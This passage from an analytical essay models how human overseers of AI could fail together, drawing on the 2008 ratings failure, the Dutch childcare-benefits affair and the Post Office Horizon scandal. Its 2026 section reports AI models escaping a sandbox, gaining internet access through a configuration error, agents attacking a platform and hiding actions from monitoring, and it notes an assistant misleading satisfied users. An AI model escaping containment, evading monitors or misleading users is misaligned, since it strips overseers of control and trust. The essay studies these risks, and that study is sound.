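This gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.57), or about 1.6. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.75 here, however many overseers we add. This definition is useful when we know the correlation but not the chance that everyone fails. But it only describes how unpredictable the number of failures is, which is not enough to determine the chance of catastrophe. Anyone who quotes an effective number should therefore say which definition they used.

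### Common mistakes

To find the chance that all ten overseers fail, we multiply the chances that each one fails given that the earlier ones have failed. In our example the first chance is 30%, the second 70%, the third 87%, and the rest about 90% each, so the product is 8.7%. The most common mistake is probably to multiply each overseer's overall chance of failing instead. Multiplying ten chances of 30% assumes that the tenth overseer would still have only a 30% chance of failing after the other nine had failed.

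The NRC adjusts for this when it assesses a fault at a nuclear plant. If poor work on one component could have affected its backups too, analysts raise their estimate of the chance of common-cause failure. The NRC has found that this adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the fault's importance. Likewise, someone who finds that one regulator has stopped reading its reports should become more worried about the other regulators.

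Another mistake is to measure correlation only in calm periods. Suppose researchers study the ten overseers while pressure is low. They would correctly find that each fails 10% of the time and that the failures are independent. They might then conclude that all ten will fail with probability 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, when the true figure is 8.7%. More data from calm periods would make them more confident in the wrong figure. Records from before AI could do an overseer's job cheaply may have this problem.

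Even with data from good and bad times, a simple method can miss part of the correlation between failures. Doria and colleagues studied credit-card holders in Taiwan and found that a standard statistical technique, which captured only simple relationships between people's circumstances and their chance of default, underestimated joint losses. More flexible machine-learning methods did better.

People worried about gradual disempowerment may make the opposite mistake and treat correlation as proof that the risk is high. Ten overseers that always fail together, but do so only 1% of the time, will all fail 1% of the time, whereas ten independent overseers that each fail 90% of the time will all fail 35% of the time. Evidence that overseers share an AI model or a competitive incentive helps us estimate the correlation, but we still need separate evidence that they are likely to fail.

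The chance that all the overseers fail together can't be higher than the chance that the most reliable one fails. If nine overseers each have a 30% chance of failing but a very robust court has only a 2% chance, all ten fail at most 2% of the time. The court gives much less protection if eight failures are enough for catastrophe, because eight of the other nine could fail without it. The upper limit is then 34%. Pointing to one very reliable institution therefore answers the claim that every overseer will fail, but not necessarily the claim that enough of them will fail to cause a catastrophe.

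### Nobody has measured the inputs

Nobody has measured these inputs for real institutions: how likely a given regulator, court or newspaper is to stop checking delegated decisions, how likely high pressure is, and how much worse overseers would perform under it. There is also no agreed record of which overseers have already failed. Fontana and colleagues note that observations of joint default are scarce even in lending, where lenders know when a borrower has stopped paying.

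The answer is also very sensitive to these numbers. The next table keeps a 25% chance of high pressure and an average failure rate of 30%, and changes only how overseers respond to pressure:

| Chance of failing under high pressure | Chance under low pressure | At least 8 fail | All 10 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 17% | 9.6% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 23% | 8.7% |
| 100% | 7% | 25% | 25% |

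The chance that all ten fail varies about a thousandfold between the rows, and the average failure rate can't be used to choose between them. The chance that eight or more fail varies less, by a factor of 18. A precise-looking estimate of the risk of gradual disempowerment would mostly depend on which row its author found plausible.

If joint failure is likely at all, nearly all of the risk comes from times of high pressure. The chance of eight or more failures is then roughly the chance of high pressure multiplied by the chance that at least eight overseers give way under it. How well overseers behave in ordinary years has almost no effect on the result, so the best evidence would come from times when many of them faced the same strong pressure at once.

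## Comparing the estimate with past cases in which many overseers failed together

Official inquiries have closely studied some past cases in which many overseers failed together. Before 2008, banks, investors and regulators relied on rating agencies that rated risky mortgage securities as extremely safe. In the Netherlands, ministers, parliament and the highest administrative court let the tax office ruin parents over small mistakes in their childcare claims. In Britain, courts convicted about a thousand people on evidence from the Post Office's faulty accounting system.

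Several overseers failing together doesn't by itself show that their failures were connected. Suppose four overseers each miss 20% of bad policies. If they fail independently, all four will miss about one bad policy in 625, so a country that tried 5,000 bad policies would still have about eight such disasters. To tell connected failures from bad luck, we have to find out why each overseer failed, and especially whether it relied on something that had misled the others.

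### Mortgage securities before 2008

A mortgage-backed security pays investors out of the repayments on a pool of home loans. Banks divided these securities into slices. Owners of the top slice received payment first, so they lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, repeated the process with slices of other securities, often riskier ones. Rating agencies graded each slice, with AAA for the safest.

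S&P, one of the two largest rating agencies, reported that only 0.04% of the mortgage securities it had originally rated AAA had defaulted by September 2007, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a US Senate subcommittee's report. But house prices had risen for most of the period that figure covered. S&P's AAA rating implied that a CDO had about a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% of AAA-rated CDOs defaulted, more than 200 times the implied rate, according to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012).

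Starting in July 2007, S&P and its main rival, Moody's, cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs to junk. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* records that S&P downgraded or issued warnings about more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs on one day in January 2008.

Not every downgrade led to a large loss. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that ordinary AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. The worst errors were in CDOs, whose ratings depended more on assumptions about how often loans would default together.

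The agencies' models varied, but the one-factor model described earlier illustrates the problem. Suppose the top slice of a very large pool loses money only if more than 20% of the loans default. Its chance of a loss is then:

| Average chance that a loan defaults | Weak shared factor (ρ = 0.1) | Stronger shared factor (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 15% |

If the average default rate is 5%, strengthening the shared factor makes a loss about 12 times as likely. Doubling the default rate while the shared factor stays weak makes a loss about 17 times as likely, and making both changes makes it about 40 times as likely. An agency would have badly underestimated the danger if it assumed too little correlation, or if it got the correlation right but was too optimistic about borrowers.

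The agencies probably made both mistakes. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) offers anecdotal evidence that a main cause of the bad ratings was reliance on models that ignored how a weak economy makes loans default together. Griffin and Tang list unrealistic assumptions about the housing market as a possible explanation. The agencies had little data on high-risk loans or on periods of falling house prices, much like someone who measures correlation only in calm years.

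The rating agencies' mistakes mattered so much because other overseers used ratings in place of their own checks. Investors relied on ratings to judge safety, and regulators let banks hold less capital against AAA securities. A bank's risk managers, a pension fund and a regulator could all accept the same CDO based only on the agencies' opinion.

Competition made the agencies' ratings less reliable. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could choose whichever agency gave the highest ones. *Credit Rating Crisis* found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as we would expect if banks shopped for ratings. But more than 80% of the securities had ratings from two or three agencies, so banks had less opportunity to shop. A blind spot shared by the agencies probably explains more of the failure than shopping does.

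Mark Froeba, a former Moody's employee, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the company had given up its "analytical distinctiveness". HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* reports that he thought the old Moody's might have had the stature to stop the subprime bubble. Nobody can test that, and former employees often think a company was better in their day. The investor Warren Buffett, whose firm was Moody's largest shareholder, described the industry as a duopoly before he testified to the commission. Having only two dominant firms evidently doesn't prevent harmful competition if companies can choose which firm rates them.

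Both agencies had been publishing warnings about the mortgage market since 2003 but kept issuing inflated ratings for another four years. No overseer stopped them, and mortgage defaults eventually forced them to respond. The United States lost nearly nine million jobs in the recession that followed, although bad ratings were only one of its causes.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance, but they have to pay part of the cost themselves. For about ten years, the tax office took an "all or nothing" approach to mistakes. A parent who received €10,000 and failed to pay €100 of her own share could have to repay the whole €10,000, even though she had already spent it on childcare.

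The law didn't clearly require the strict approach, according to the Dutch parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). In 2009, the government's own lawyer, the State Advocate, recommended assessing each case individually, although he thought the strict approach could be argued for. The tax office chose the strict approach and asked the courts to confirm it. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, sided with the tax office.

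The court's decision then weakened another overseer. In late 2012, Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, wanted to collect only the contributions that a group of parents had failed to pay. But after a new ruling by the Council of State, his officials told him the law required him to demand full repayment, and he gave in. The tax office had in effect turned its own choice into a legal obligation, and neither the minister nor the court felt responsible for it.

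Other overseers also had chances to intervene:

| Overseer | Chance to intervene | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Could have allowed exceptions for hardship in the 2005 law | Considered an amendment but never voted on it |
| Two ministries | Tax officials proposed in 2014 to reclaim only the missing contributions | Officials at the social affairs ministry opposed a change, and neither minister pursued it |
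| Tax office's objections staff | Could have corrected individual decisions | Worked slowly and without enough independence |
| Tax office's managers | An internal adviser recommended compensating one group of parents in March 2017 | Rejected the advice and didn't tell the minister about it |

Parliament also struggled to oversee the policy later because ministries gave it late, incomplete or wrong information. Ministers complained that their own officials did the same to them.

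The main common cause was political pressure to stop fraud. In 2013, the Dutch media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had claimed benefits using fake addresses. The cabinet set up a committee on fraud, chaired by the prime minister. The tax office received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that amount every year by reducing incorrect payments. This gave it a financial reason to find mistakes, and few politicians wanted to look soft on fraud.

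Automated risk selection played a limited part. A self-learning model picked out suspicious applications, which staff then checked. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The 2020 inquiry did not cover risk profiles, so we can't learn from it how much of the harm they caused. But people chose the repayment rules, and in some of the worst investigations, officials suspected a childcare agency and then treated all its customers as suspects. Even a perfectly accurate model would have sent parents who had made small mistakes to an office that demanded all the money back.

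Officials also didn't need AI in order to stop looking at individual cases. A February 2016 memo proposed clearing 7,000 requests for affordable repayment plans by labelling parents who owed more than €3,000 as malicious or grossly negligent by default. The inquiry couldn't establish what became of the proposal.

The tax office applied those labels to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. In a later sample, 94% of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. People with the label usually had to repay their debts in full within two years, and could lose their cars or homes if they didn't. The authorities also took hundreds of children from their parents as a result of the affair, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

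The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, published a report on one group of families in August 2017. Ministers treated it as an isolated case. But the newspaper *Trouw*, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and several members of parliament kept asking questions, and by June 2019 the responsible minister had accepted that officials wrongly treated parents as fraudsters. The Council of State reversed its position that October. The government resigned in January 2021, after promising each affected family at least €30,000 (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

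### The Post Office Horizon affair

Horizon is the accounting system that the state-owned Post Office began installing in its British branches in 1999. Contractors called postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them liable for apparent losses. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had never occurred. Some senior Post Office staff knew or should have known this, yet the Post Office maintained for years that Horizon's figures were always accurate.

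Almost everyone who checked a postmaster's accounts started from Horizon's figures. Post Office auditors counted the cash in a branch and compared it with Horizon's total, and investigators treated a shortfall as evidence of theft. In England and Wales, the Post Office then brought the prosecution itself. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, public prosecutors decided whether to prosecute, but they also relied on Horizon in most or all of their cases, so their independence from the Post Office gave postmasters little protection.

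Ernst & Young, which audited the Post Office's accounts at the time, advised it in 2011 to tighten its controls over the Horizon system. This useful security warning didn't lead the Post Office to stop prosecuting people. Ministers tended to treat complaints about Horizon as a matter for the company, even though the government owned it. The first volume of the inquiry's report leaves the detailed evidence on who knew what to later volumes, so it is too early to say how much blame each party deserves.

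The law made it harder for courts to correct the mistake. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, a rule that Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, traces to a classic presumption about "mechanical instruments". A defendant in principle needs only a little evidence to challenge it, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, but the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records that could have shown what was wrong. A separate expert briefing, *Presumption that computers are reliable*, describes the challenge as often insurmountable when a large institution runs the system.

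The presumption can go wrong even with a very reliable computer. Suppose 12,000 branches each close their accounts once a month, and one account in 10,000 shows a false loss. About 14 postmasters a year would then face losses that never happened, and a court that reasons from the system's 99.99% accuracy would get every one of those cases wrong.

Many postmasters also had a strong incentive to plead guilty. Prosecutors often charged them with both theft and false accounting, and admitting to false accounting made immediate imprisonment less likely. When a postmaster pleaded guilty, the court didn't have to test Horizon's figures at trial. The conviction then looked like independent support for Horizon, although nobody had checked the figures.

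Some courts did resist, and between 50 and 60 of the people charged were not convicted. But Horizon stayed in use, and each acquittal did little for other postmasters because courts usually saw one defendant at a time, with little sign of how many others had reported the same problem.

Postmasters had complained almost from the start, and a group of them formed an alliance in 2009. Later, 555 claimants sued the Post Office together, and in 2019 Mr Justice Fraser accepted their main arguments. Hearing the claims together let one judge see a pattern that hundreds of separate prosecutions had hidden. It was also extremely expensive, and most of the Post Office's £58 million settlement went on legal fees, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

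A television drama about the Post Office scandal drew more than ten million viewers in early 2024. Parliament passed a law that year to overturn convictions. *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (The Justice Gap, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice had quashed 611 convictions under the law. Courts had convicted about 1,000 people in all, and about 236 went to prison. Families attribute 13 suicides to the scandal. The inquiry considers this a real possibility but couldn't confirm it. By 30 September 2026, compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

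### How the failures were connected

| | Mortgage securities | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers that failed | Rating agencies, banks, investors, regulators | Tax office, ministers, parliament, Council of State | Post Office, its auditors, ministers, criminal courts |
| Main shared cause | Similar models, and fees from the banks they rated | Pressure to stop fraud | Reliance on one system's figures |
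| From early warning to reversal | About 4 years (2003–2007) | About 10 years (2009–2019) | About 20 years (1999–2019) |
| Who or what ended it | Borrowers' defaults | Ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament | 555 claimants and a High Court judge |

All three cases support the claim that formally separate overseers can fail for related reasons. Horizon is closest to the beta-factor model, in which a single shared cause disables every overseer, although the acquittals show that not every court failed. The mortgage case looks more like varying pressure, since the agencies' assumptions held until house prices fell.

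The Dutch affair does not fit either model as well, because one overseer's decision gave the next a reason not to act. The minister had deferred to the court, and the court had declined to condemn the tax office. Someone who knew only that all three accepted full repayment might have counted three independent opinions in its favour.

Recoveries can be connected too. In the Netherlands, neither the minister nor the court changed position for nearly a decade, but the minister did so in June 2019 and the court followed four months later. After the Horizon judgment, other courts, ministers and parliament gradually began to correct what they had accepted. The earlier table of repair times is based on the assumption that each overseer recovers independently. If one overseer's recovery helps the others recover, a country may be safer than that table implies, provided that at least one of them recovers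 in time.

### Would the last overseer still be independent?

If every mortgage analyst had used the same AI model, borrowers would still have run out of money. The defaults might have come later, after even more bad lending, but they would still have exposed the analysts' mistakes. A gradual loss of human influence may not produce a similar event that shows overseers they have failed.

The Dutch Ombudsman's work was useful because his staff looked at what had happened to particular families. It could have been much less useful if they had instead received summaries from the AI system that the tax office used. If that system had classified a missing signature as suspected fraud, they might have seen hundreds of fraud cases instead of hundreds of parents with incomplete forms. Ministers received somewhat similar information from human officials, who often failed to distinguish fraud from honest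 mistakes.

Courts also depend on what others choose to show them. In July 2026, the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced plans for police to use AI to find, sort and summarise evidence. This process helps determine what a defendant learns about the case, including evidence that could clear her. If the police's AI overlooked a record of a software fault, and the defence and the court searched with the same model, all three could miss it.

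There is still a good argument for using AI here. The average fraud case contains over four million documents, too many for anyone to read, and an AI system that compared thousands of postmasters' complaints might have spotted Horizon's faults much sooner. But a defence lawyer would be more likely to find the mistakes of the police's model if they used a different model or read a random sample of the documents it had rejected.

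British courts still haven't fully dealt with their dependence on ordinary software. In January 2025, the UK government's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* announced a review of the presumption that computer evidence is reliable, but the presumption still applied later that year, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. The same article describes a fault in the courts' own computer system that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear. Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, says the courts' IT failure affected over 600 cases. A judge who relied on that system could be independent of the Post Office and still not see all the evidence.

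### How far the cases can be generalised

We know about these three famous failures because they were eventually exposed. Leaving out failures that nobody has discovered would make joint failure look too rare, but leaving out the much more numerous mistakes that the first manager or judge caught straight away would make it look too common. We therefore can't use these cases to determine which row of the earlier tables is right.

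At least one older failure may have gone unnoticed for decades. Capture, an accounting system that some branches used before Horizon, also seems to have produced wrongful accusations. It received serious attention only after the Horizon affair, and in October 2026 the British government announced an independent investigation of pre-Horizon software. If the 555 claimants had lost, the public might still know very little about either system.

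Commercial competition was central only to the mortgage case. Dutch politicians competed to look tough on fraud, but the tax office had no rival that could take its work, and neither did the criminal courts that convicted postmasters. The Dutch and postmaster cases provide useful evidence about shared information, deference and political pressure, but little about what would happen if every company and country that kept its overseers lost ground to those that didn't.

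People also kept the power to reverse all three failures. Investors could stop buying CDOs, Dutch officials could recalculate the allowance, and the British parliament could overturn hundreds of convictions at once. This didn't give people back the years they had lost, but judges, officials and lawmakers still had the knowledge and authority to do the work. In gradual disempowerment, they might have lost both by the time anyone exposed the problem.

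## Looking for overseers that would resist or fail independently

People have already begun to resist AI. The Writers Guild of America, a screenwriters' union, demanded limits on its use during a strike in 2023. Protesters have gone on hunger strike against the development of more powerful models, and others have tried to corrupt training data. Jedlička, who collects these examples, thinks resistance could become strong enough to change the course of AI. If so, it might stop the run of failures long before enough overseers had failed for gradual disempowerment to happen.

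Other critics expect honest AI advisers to warn people in time, or expect the owners of AI systems to stay in control of them.

### Resistance, and whether it wins

Jedlička mainly objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. For example, automation lowers wages, which weakens workers' influence, which makes further automation easier. Feedback can also work in the other direction, as when people who lose their jobs elect a government that restricts automation.

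Protecting the remaining overseers after the first few fail could greatly reduce the chance that many fail together. Suppose each of the ten overseers has a 30% chance of failing, and people always respond to the third failure by protecting the other seven. If exactly three fail every time, each still fails 30% of the time, but eight never fail together. The failures would be negatively correlated, so even a calculation that assumes independence would overstate the risk of eight failing together.

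Jedlička slightly overstates his case, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether societies correct themselves. They don't expect the corrections to be reliable, though, and they assume that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution.

History supports Jedlička more clearly on whether people resist than on whether they win. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to protest against power looms, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička admits that such revolts often had only short-lived direct effects. Power looms and threshing machines spread anyway, so a society can have plenty of opposition to a technology and still end up roughly where it was heading.

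He gives some reasons why resistance to AI might be stronger. Many of the workers it threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. People who feel that they are losing a freedom also tend to fight for it, which psychologists call reactance. But he also expects an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs would depend on AI companies continuing to grow.

David Duvenaud fears that people could lose the right to protest because their protests would be too effective. He told Wiblin that states can tolerate civil disobedience today because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of people had the time to do that, he thinks a state that let them all protest as effectively as they can now would collapse. Governments would also have less reason to let people move around freely, since they would no longer need people to go to work.

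The Great Depression is a rough test of whether mass unemployment ends political freedom. Unemployment reached about 25% in the United States and about 30% in Germany, and democracy survived in the United States but not in Germany. Mass unemployment therefore seems to endanger political freedom without necessarily ending it. However, both governments still needed workers and soldiers, and a government that needed neither might find repression easier.

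### Countries that take different paths

Jedlička also criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. He thinks the European Union's traditions of regulation and workers' rights may help it absorb job losses, while the Communist Party's power over China's economy gives it tighter control over how AI develops. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. If these differences last, each place's main institutions might fail at different times, and some might not fail at all.

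Early decisions could make the differences last. Jedlička's example is Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a long dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks. Once a network has a standard width, changing it is extremely expensive. Similarly, a country that builds human review into its courts and ministries now might find it easier to keep later, but one that builds them around automated decisions could find those hard to replace.

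This is a good reason to expect less correlation between countries than within them. But countries still compete with each other, and the European Union has already delayed some of its rules on human oversight. A government's control over AI is also different from its people's control. China's ruling party could keep every AI system under its command while ordinary citizens lost most of the influence they have. Differences between countries therefore make it less likely that AI systems end up in charge everywhere, but they do less to protect most people from losing influence.

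### Dealing with problems as they appear

Gradual disempowerment would leave more time to respond than a sudden AI takeover, which might leave none. This suggests that we could wait and deal with it as it happens. Rules written today might solve the wrong problem, whereas in ten years people will know much more about which institutions AI has weakened and will have better AI tools for repairing them.

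This is convincing for problems that people notice while they can still fix them. Falling wages would appear in official statistics within months, and voters would demand a response. A loss of skills is harder to notice, because an office that can't work without its software seems to function normally until the software fails. Jedlička himself cites fossil fuels as a technology whose long-term risks became clear only after societies had come to depend on it. Countries still burn a great deal of coal decades after their governments learned of those risks, so noticing a problem isn't always enough.

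Someone might also accept that gradual disempowerment is possible but think other dangers from AI are more likely. Duvenaud partly agrees. He puts the chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%, but he thinks people will most likely become somewhat disempowered and then lose control through misaligned AI or a faster takeover. He considers research on those more familiar dangers badly underfunded.

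Partial disempowerment could matter a lot even if complete disempowerment never happened. A society that had dismissed most of the people who could check its AI systems would be less likely to notice that one of those systems was planning a takeover.

### When handing over decisions is a good idea

Human officials can be biased, tired or corrupt, so keeping them in charge also harms people. If an AI system reliably did what people wanted and made fewer mistakes than officials do, insisting on human decisions could expose people to avoidable mistakes.

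We can accept that AI should make many decisions without accepting that people should give up the power to take them back. Airline passengers don't fly the plane, but they can choose another airline, and regulators can ground the whole fleet. Giving up that kind of power would require very strong evidence, more than a few good years, that the system would keep serving people well for as long as they had to live with it.

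By late 2026, commentators were calling the deliberate transfer of the future to AI "handoverism". Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that critics accused Anthropic of planning such a transfer and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. A week later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz wrote that many people had come out against the idea. He agreed, but warned that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan" and that very strong forces would push towards a handover anyway.

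That is a fair description of the difficulty. Nearly everybody could oppose the outcome while making decisions that brought it about.

### Advisers who would warn us

Suppose a minister is about to let an AI system run her department. She first asks her own AI adviser whether she would still be in charge afterwards. If the adviser is capable and honest, it tells her that within five years she would be signing papers she couldn't understand, so she changes the plan. For this to work, she only has to want to keep her job and its powers. She doesn't need to care about humanity or cooperate with anyone.

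If everyone with power had such an adviser, it is hard to see how they could all lose control by accident. This is probably the best objection to the idea that disempowerment could happen even if each AI system did what its operator wanted.

But a warning helps only people who can act on it. Hammer Co.'s owner already understood what she was giving up, and her problem was the competitor with robots. The adviser might likewise tell the minister that avoiding disempowerment would require reforming the entire government, which she has no power to do.

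People also have to want honest advice. The ratings of Claude conversations described earlier suggest that people can be happy with an assistant that has misled them. Leaders have often surrounded themselves with flatterers, and companies that sell AI advice have a commercial reason to please their customers. If most advisers ran on the same few models, they might also all overlook slow political change and give many people the same false reassurance.

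Good advisers might still solve the competition problem by helping rivals reach agreements. Ten firms could each promise to keep human reviewers if the other nine did too, and their advisers could draft the contract and watch for cheating. But the advisers could also find cleverer ways to cheat, or advise each firm to hold out for a larger share of the benefits. Much of this objection depends on whether agreements become easier or harder to reach as everyone gets smarter, which is an open question.

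### Would human owners keep control?

Even if AI did all the work, the profits would go to shareholders, who could spend them as they liked, and governments could tax the profits to support everyone else. On this view, AI would concentrate power in a small group of people, which is bad for almost everyone but isn't the same as humanity losing control.

Duvenaud replies that ownership doesn't guarantee power. Kings once owned nearly everything and had absolute authority, he says, yet they ended up as figureheads with very little freedom to act. The comparison is useful but doesn't fully support his argument. English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. The power also went to other people rather than to something with no human members.

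His economic scenario unfolds more slowly. He expects the early decades to be pleasant for many people, with cheap goods and luxury apartments, while a machine economy grows around them. Trouble starts when land or energy becomes scarce again. If the economy and land prices both grew by 10% a year while a family's income grew by 2%, land would be almost ten times less affordable for that family after 30 years. The rest of society might also come to think it selfish for a few people to use an acre that could support millions of digital minds.

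A family whose investments grew as fast as the economy wouldn't have this problem. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep a small share of the wealth forever. He thinks they would still be very vulnerable, because their property would depend on a government and an economy that no longer needed them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether keeping control costs something once or every year. Suppose two equally large companies would both grow by 10% a year, and one of them pays to make sure that its AI systems obey its shareholders:

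| Cost of keeping control | Its share of the market after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| A one-time loss of 20% of its size | 44% | 44% |
| Growth of 8% a year instead of 10% | 29% | 14% |

Keeping control of AI systems might require a one-time delay of a few months for extra research on making them obedient. It might also cause delays every year while people work to understand and approve each important decision. If owners can set a goal and let their AI systems pursue it at full speed, they may keep control with little delay. They would then have to trust systems whose decisions they no longer kept up with, so whether the yearly delays can end depends on how reliable those systems are.

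Even if owners keep control, most people own very little. If a few thousand shareholders kept their influence and wealth, that might be little comfort to people who had lost their jobs, their influence over the government and their share of the economy.

### What "aligned" means

People who argue about whether aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment often mean different things by "aligned". The table shows how much depends on the definition:

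| An aligned AI system is one that | Would it warn people? | Would the people nominally in charge keep control? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its user's instructions | If someone asked and wanted a frank answer | Probably, if giving instructions didn't put them at a disadvantage |
| Serves the institution that runs it | Perhaps not, if the institution benefited from the change | Not necessarily |
| Does what people would want after careful thought | Yes | Yes, unless they had good reasons to give it up |

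When Kulveit and colleagues claim that alignment isn't enough, they mean AI systems that do what their designers intend, which is close to the first two rows. A government's AI system, for example, might faithfully protect the government's budget and authority while the president became a figurehead. Critics who say aligned AI would solve the problem often seem to mean something closer to the third row. Both sides could be right about the kind of system they are describing.

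The definition settles much of the argument over advisers and over whether a handover could be good. It doesn't settle how strong competition will be or whether protesters will win. It also leaves open whether rule by a few rich people should count as disempowerment, because that depends on whose influence we care about.

Nobody knows how to reliably build an AI system that puts users' considered interests above their immediate requests. AI developers may also not want to sell one, because it would sometimes refuse to do what customers were paying for.

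### Resistance in 2026

AI developers' behaviour in 2026 offers some evidence about whether overseers resist competitive pressure. In August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. A day later, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that development of the most advanced models seemed "sort of paused", although the companies had no formal agreement. He compared this to a yellow flag in a Formula 1 race, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake.

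The incidents also changed what company leaders said in public. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) describes how Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for "pacing the frontier" after a series of incidents, including an attack by AI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. An open letter was also titled "Pacing the Frontier".

OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company announced in October that it had barred internet access, used teams of AI agents to look for ways out, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security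 concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

The pause lasted only eleven days, but it led to real repairs. However, outsiders could check only some of the company's work. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they said they hadn't verified this.

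The race soon continued, and by mid-November OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released new models, as Zvi's *AI #195* records. Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, which gave it many new owners with an interest in growth.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and denied that any safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were about to join them. Smaller-scale research continued, so the company would lose less than six weeks of progress.

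Anthropic's action is better evidence of resistance than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic acted without a new emergency and shortly after becoming answerable to public shareholders. But it came at the end of a year full of emergencies, and it fell far short of a promise to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

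### Politicians who disagreed

Politicians didn't all take the same position on AI oversight. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). But according to Siegler, his administration was also planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, so even the White House wasn't consistently opposed to oversight. In November, Zvi noted that senators were calling for action on AI.

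Although the president refused to slow AI, some states passed their own laws. Illinois adopted a law on AI audits, and California banned employers from firing people solely on an AI system's decision. These laws might not have passed if one person had controlled all of American government. Some overseers can therefore act when a more powerful one won't, but a later federal law could override the states.

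California's ban is the response most relevant to gradual disempowerment, because it keeps a person involved in an ordinary decision that a company might otherwise delegate to software. But a manager who approved every dismissal the software suggested might comply with the law while providing little oversight.

Most of the other responses were about how quickly companies develop dangerous models, not how much everyone else delegates to existing ones. Parrack defines pacing as slowing research on the most advanced AI while companies continue to deploy it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates a plan in which an AI company cuts the share of its computing power spent on making models more capable from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. That might make a sudden loss of control less likely, but it could also make AI cheaper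 and speed up delegation in the rest of the economy. A country could therefore slow AI research successfully and still let its overseers fail.

### How overseers can recover together

Correlation makes overseers more likely to fail together, but it can also help them recover together. A firm that drops its safeguards only after a rival does may also be willing to restore them once a rival goes first. A few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become, though proposing limits is much easier than delaying.

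A visible shock can reach many overseers at once, including those that don't watch each other. To see how much this could help, return to the country with ten overseers that each work for ten years on average before failing and then take 40 years to recover. Now suppose that an occasional shock, such as a major scandal, restores every failed overseer at once:

| Average time between shocks | Chance that at least eight are out of action |
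|---|---|
| No shocks | 68% |
| 50 years | 49% |
| 10 years | 16% |

The overseers still fail as easily as before and recover just as slowly between shocks, so the improvement comes entirely from their recovering together when a shock occurs. Estimating the risk from the ordinary repair time alone would therefore overstate it for a country where scandals regularly led many overseers to recover at once.

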